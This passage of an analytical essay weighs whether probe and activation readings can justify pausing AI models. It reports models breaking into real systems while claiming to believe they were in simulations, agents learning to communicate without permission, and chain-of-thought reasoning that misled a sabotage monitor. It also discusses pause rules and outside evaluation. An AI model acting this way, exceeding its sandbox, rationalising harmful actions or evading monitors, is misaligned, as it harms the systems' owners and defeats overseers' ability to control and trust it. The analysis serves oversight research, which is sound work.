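The researchers then looked for signs of doubt in the activations. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It registered words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of tokens in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control sentences. Anthropic's other tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model reasoned that the environment was simulated, these descriptions suggested it was real.

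Anthropic considers these results "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal beliefs. This caution is justified because the description tool sometimes invents details. The 44 cases would be stronger evidence if Anthropic could compare them with results from a model that sincerely believed in the simulation.

Anthropic did try a comparison on a second model, which had broken into other companies' systems. In 210 answers this model said it wouldn't attack real targets but carried on with its task anyway, and the tool found signs of rationalisation in ten of them. It found no reliable signs in answers where the model decided to stop. There appear to have been only 15 of those, though. Even if the signs were equally common in both groups, the chance of finding none in 15 answers would be

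$$\left(1 - \frac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 0.48$$

So the comparison hardly helps to rule out an innocent explanation.

Changing what Mythos 5 saw gave clearer results, which an outsider can follow without knowing what an activation is. When the model was about to commit to the upload, the researchers added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45 percent of runs, as often as before. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the server was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

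Anthropic's researchers say they trust the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. That experience didn't prevent the mistake in July. The same chain of thought also misled a monitor built to catch sabotage and unusual recklessness, which flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's thoughts and about 50 percent when the researchers removed them.

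Casar's office had asked Anthropic for evidence from outside the transcripts, because a model might reason its way past its own correct conclusion. Anthropic could offer only weak evidence, but the request shows that at least some outsiders want internal evidence when they have reason to distrust what a model writes.

### The decision nobody has had to make in public

None of the leaders in these cases had to act on a probe reading alone. They knew that their models had broken into real systems, or had seen them misbehave in training or tests. Their decisions therefore don't show how they would respond to an ambiguous reading from a model that had done nothing visibly wrong.

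The stops were also limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies had taken measures such as slowing releases, "but neither is stopping". We can infer little from a two-week pause about how strong the evidence would have to be for the company to give up its best model while a rival is two months behind. Anthropic also kept its models in use after raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, a change reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

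Companies have sometimes failed to act on weaker warnings. OpenAI didn't escalate the signs from late May. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the faults stayed in training longer. People could check these warnings by reading a log or trying a task. A probe score is harder to check, so reviewers would probably find it even easier to dismiss.

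### How outsiders could come to trust a reading

To check a probe reading, outsiders need access to the model, or at least to its recorded activations. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but nobody can work out the activations from the text alone.

The outside reviews so far have dealt mainly with behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face intrusion. Their investigation therefore leaves out the training in May and June, when the agents first learned to communicate without permission, and the warning that OpenAI failed to escalate.

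Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic doesn't mention activations in its description of the access. Still, preparing for the review was useful, because Anthropic came across the transcripts that led to the fourth incident while collecting material for METR.

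Independent tests of the detector would address the sceptic's doubt more directly. Suppose an outside group keeps 20 sound models of its own, and the company has to fix its probe and threshold before it sees them. If the probe flags none of them, the group can be fairly confident that it flags fewer than about 14 percent of sound models, because

$$0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$$

The committee member who had put $q$ at 30 percent could then lower it to 14 percent. That would raise the highest possible likelihood ratio from about 3.3 to 7, and the highest possible probability of misalignment from 45 to 64 percent, well above the 47 percent threshold.

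The test helps only if the 20 models resemble the suspect model, and OpenBrain couldn't arrange that for Agent-4. The outside group should also include aligned models with odd habits in the test, since double negatives were enough to set off the probes in the auditing game. The group would have to repeat the test whenever the company trained the suspect model further.

Fixing the threshold in advance makes it harder for leaders to demand more evidence once they have seen what stopping would cost. OpenAI's commitment to pause at the Critical level seems to have worked this way in August. But a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise. Vague commitments are weaker still. OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop development when continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but the company decides what is unacceptable.

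Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the monitoring includes "activation classifiers", which are presumably probes or something close to them. If their scores can trigger a severe alert, an ambiguous reading could now stop a training run by default.

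The rule will last only if false alarms are rare. A person who takes the full half-hour on each alert can check 16 in an eight-hour day. If there were many more, OpenAI would have to keep interrupting its research, and its staff would be under pressure to dismiss alerts without checking them properly. Pausing one run is also a far smaller sacrifice than withdrawing a model, so the company could follow this rule and still use a model like Agent-4.

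A safety case would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to argue that the whole model is safe to use. OpenBrain would then have to account for the warning signs about Agent-4, and inconclusive evidence would count against continuing. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by requiring Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use, but outsiders have little to rely on when a company sets its own requirement and judges whether it has met it.

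In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. If their access includes activations, the evaluators could watch researchers set a threshold and see the raw scores. They would also need the right to publish their findings. Otherwise, the public might have to depend on a leak, as it does in *AI 2027*.
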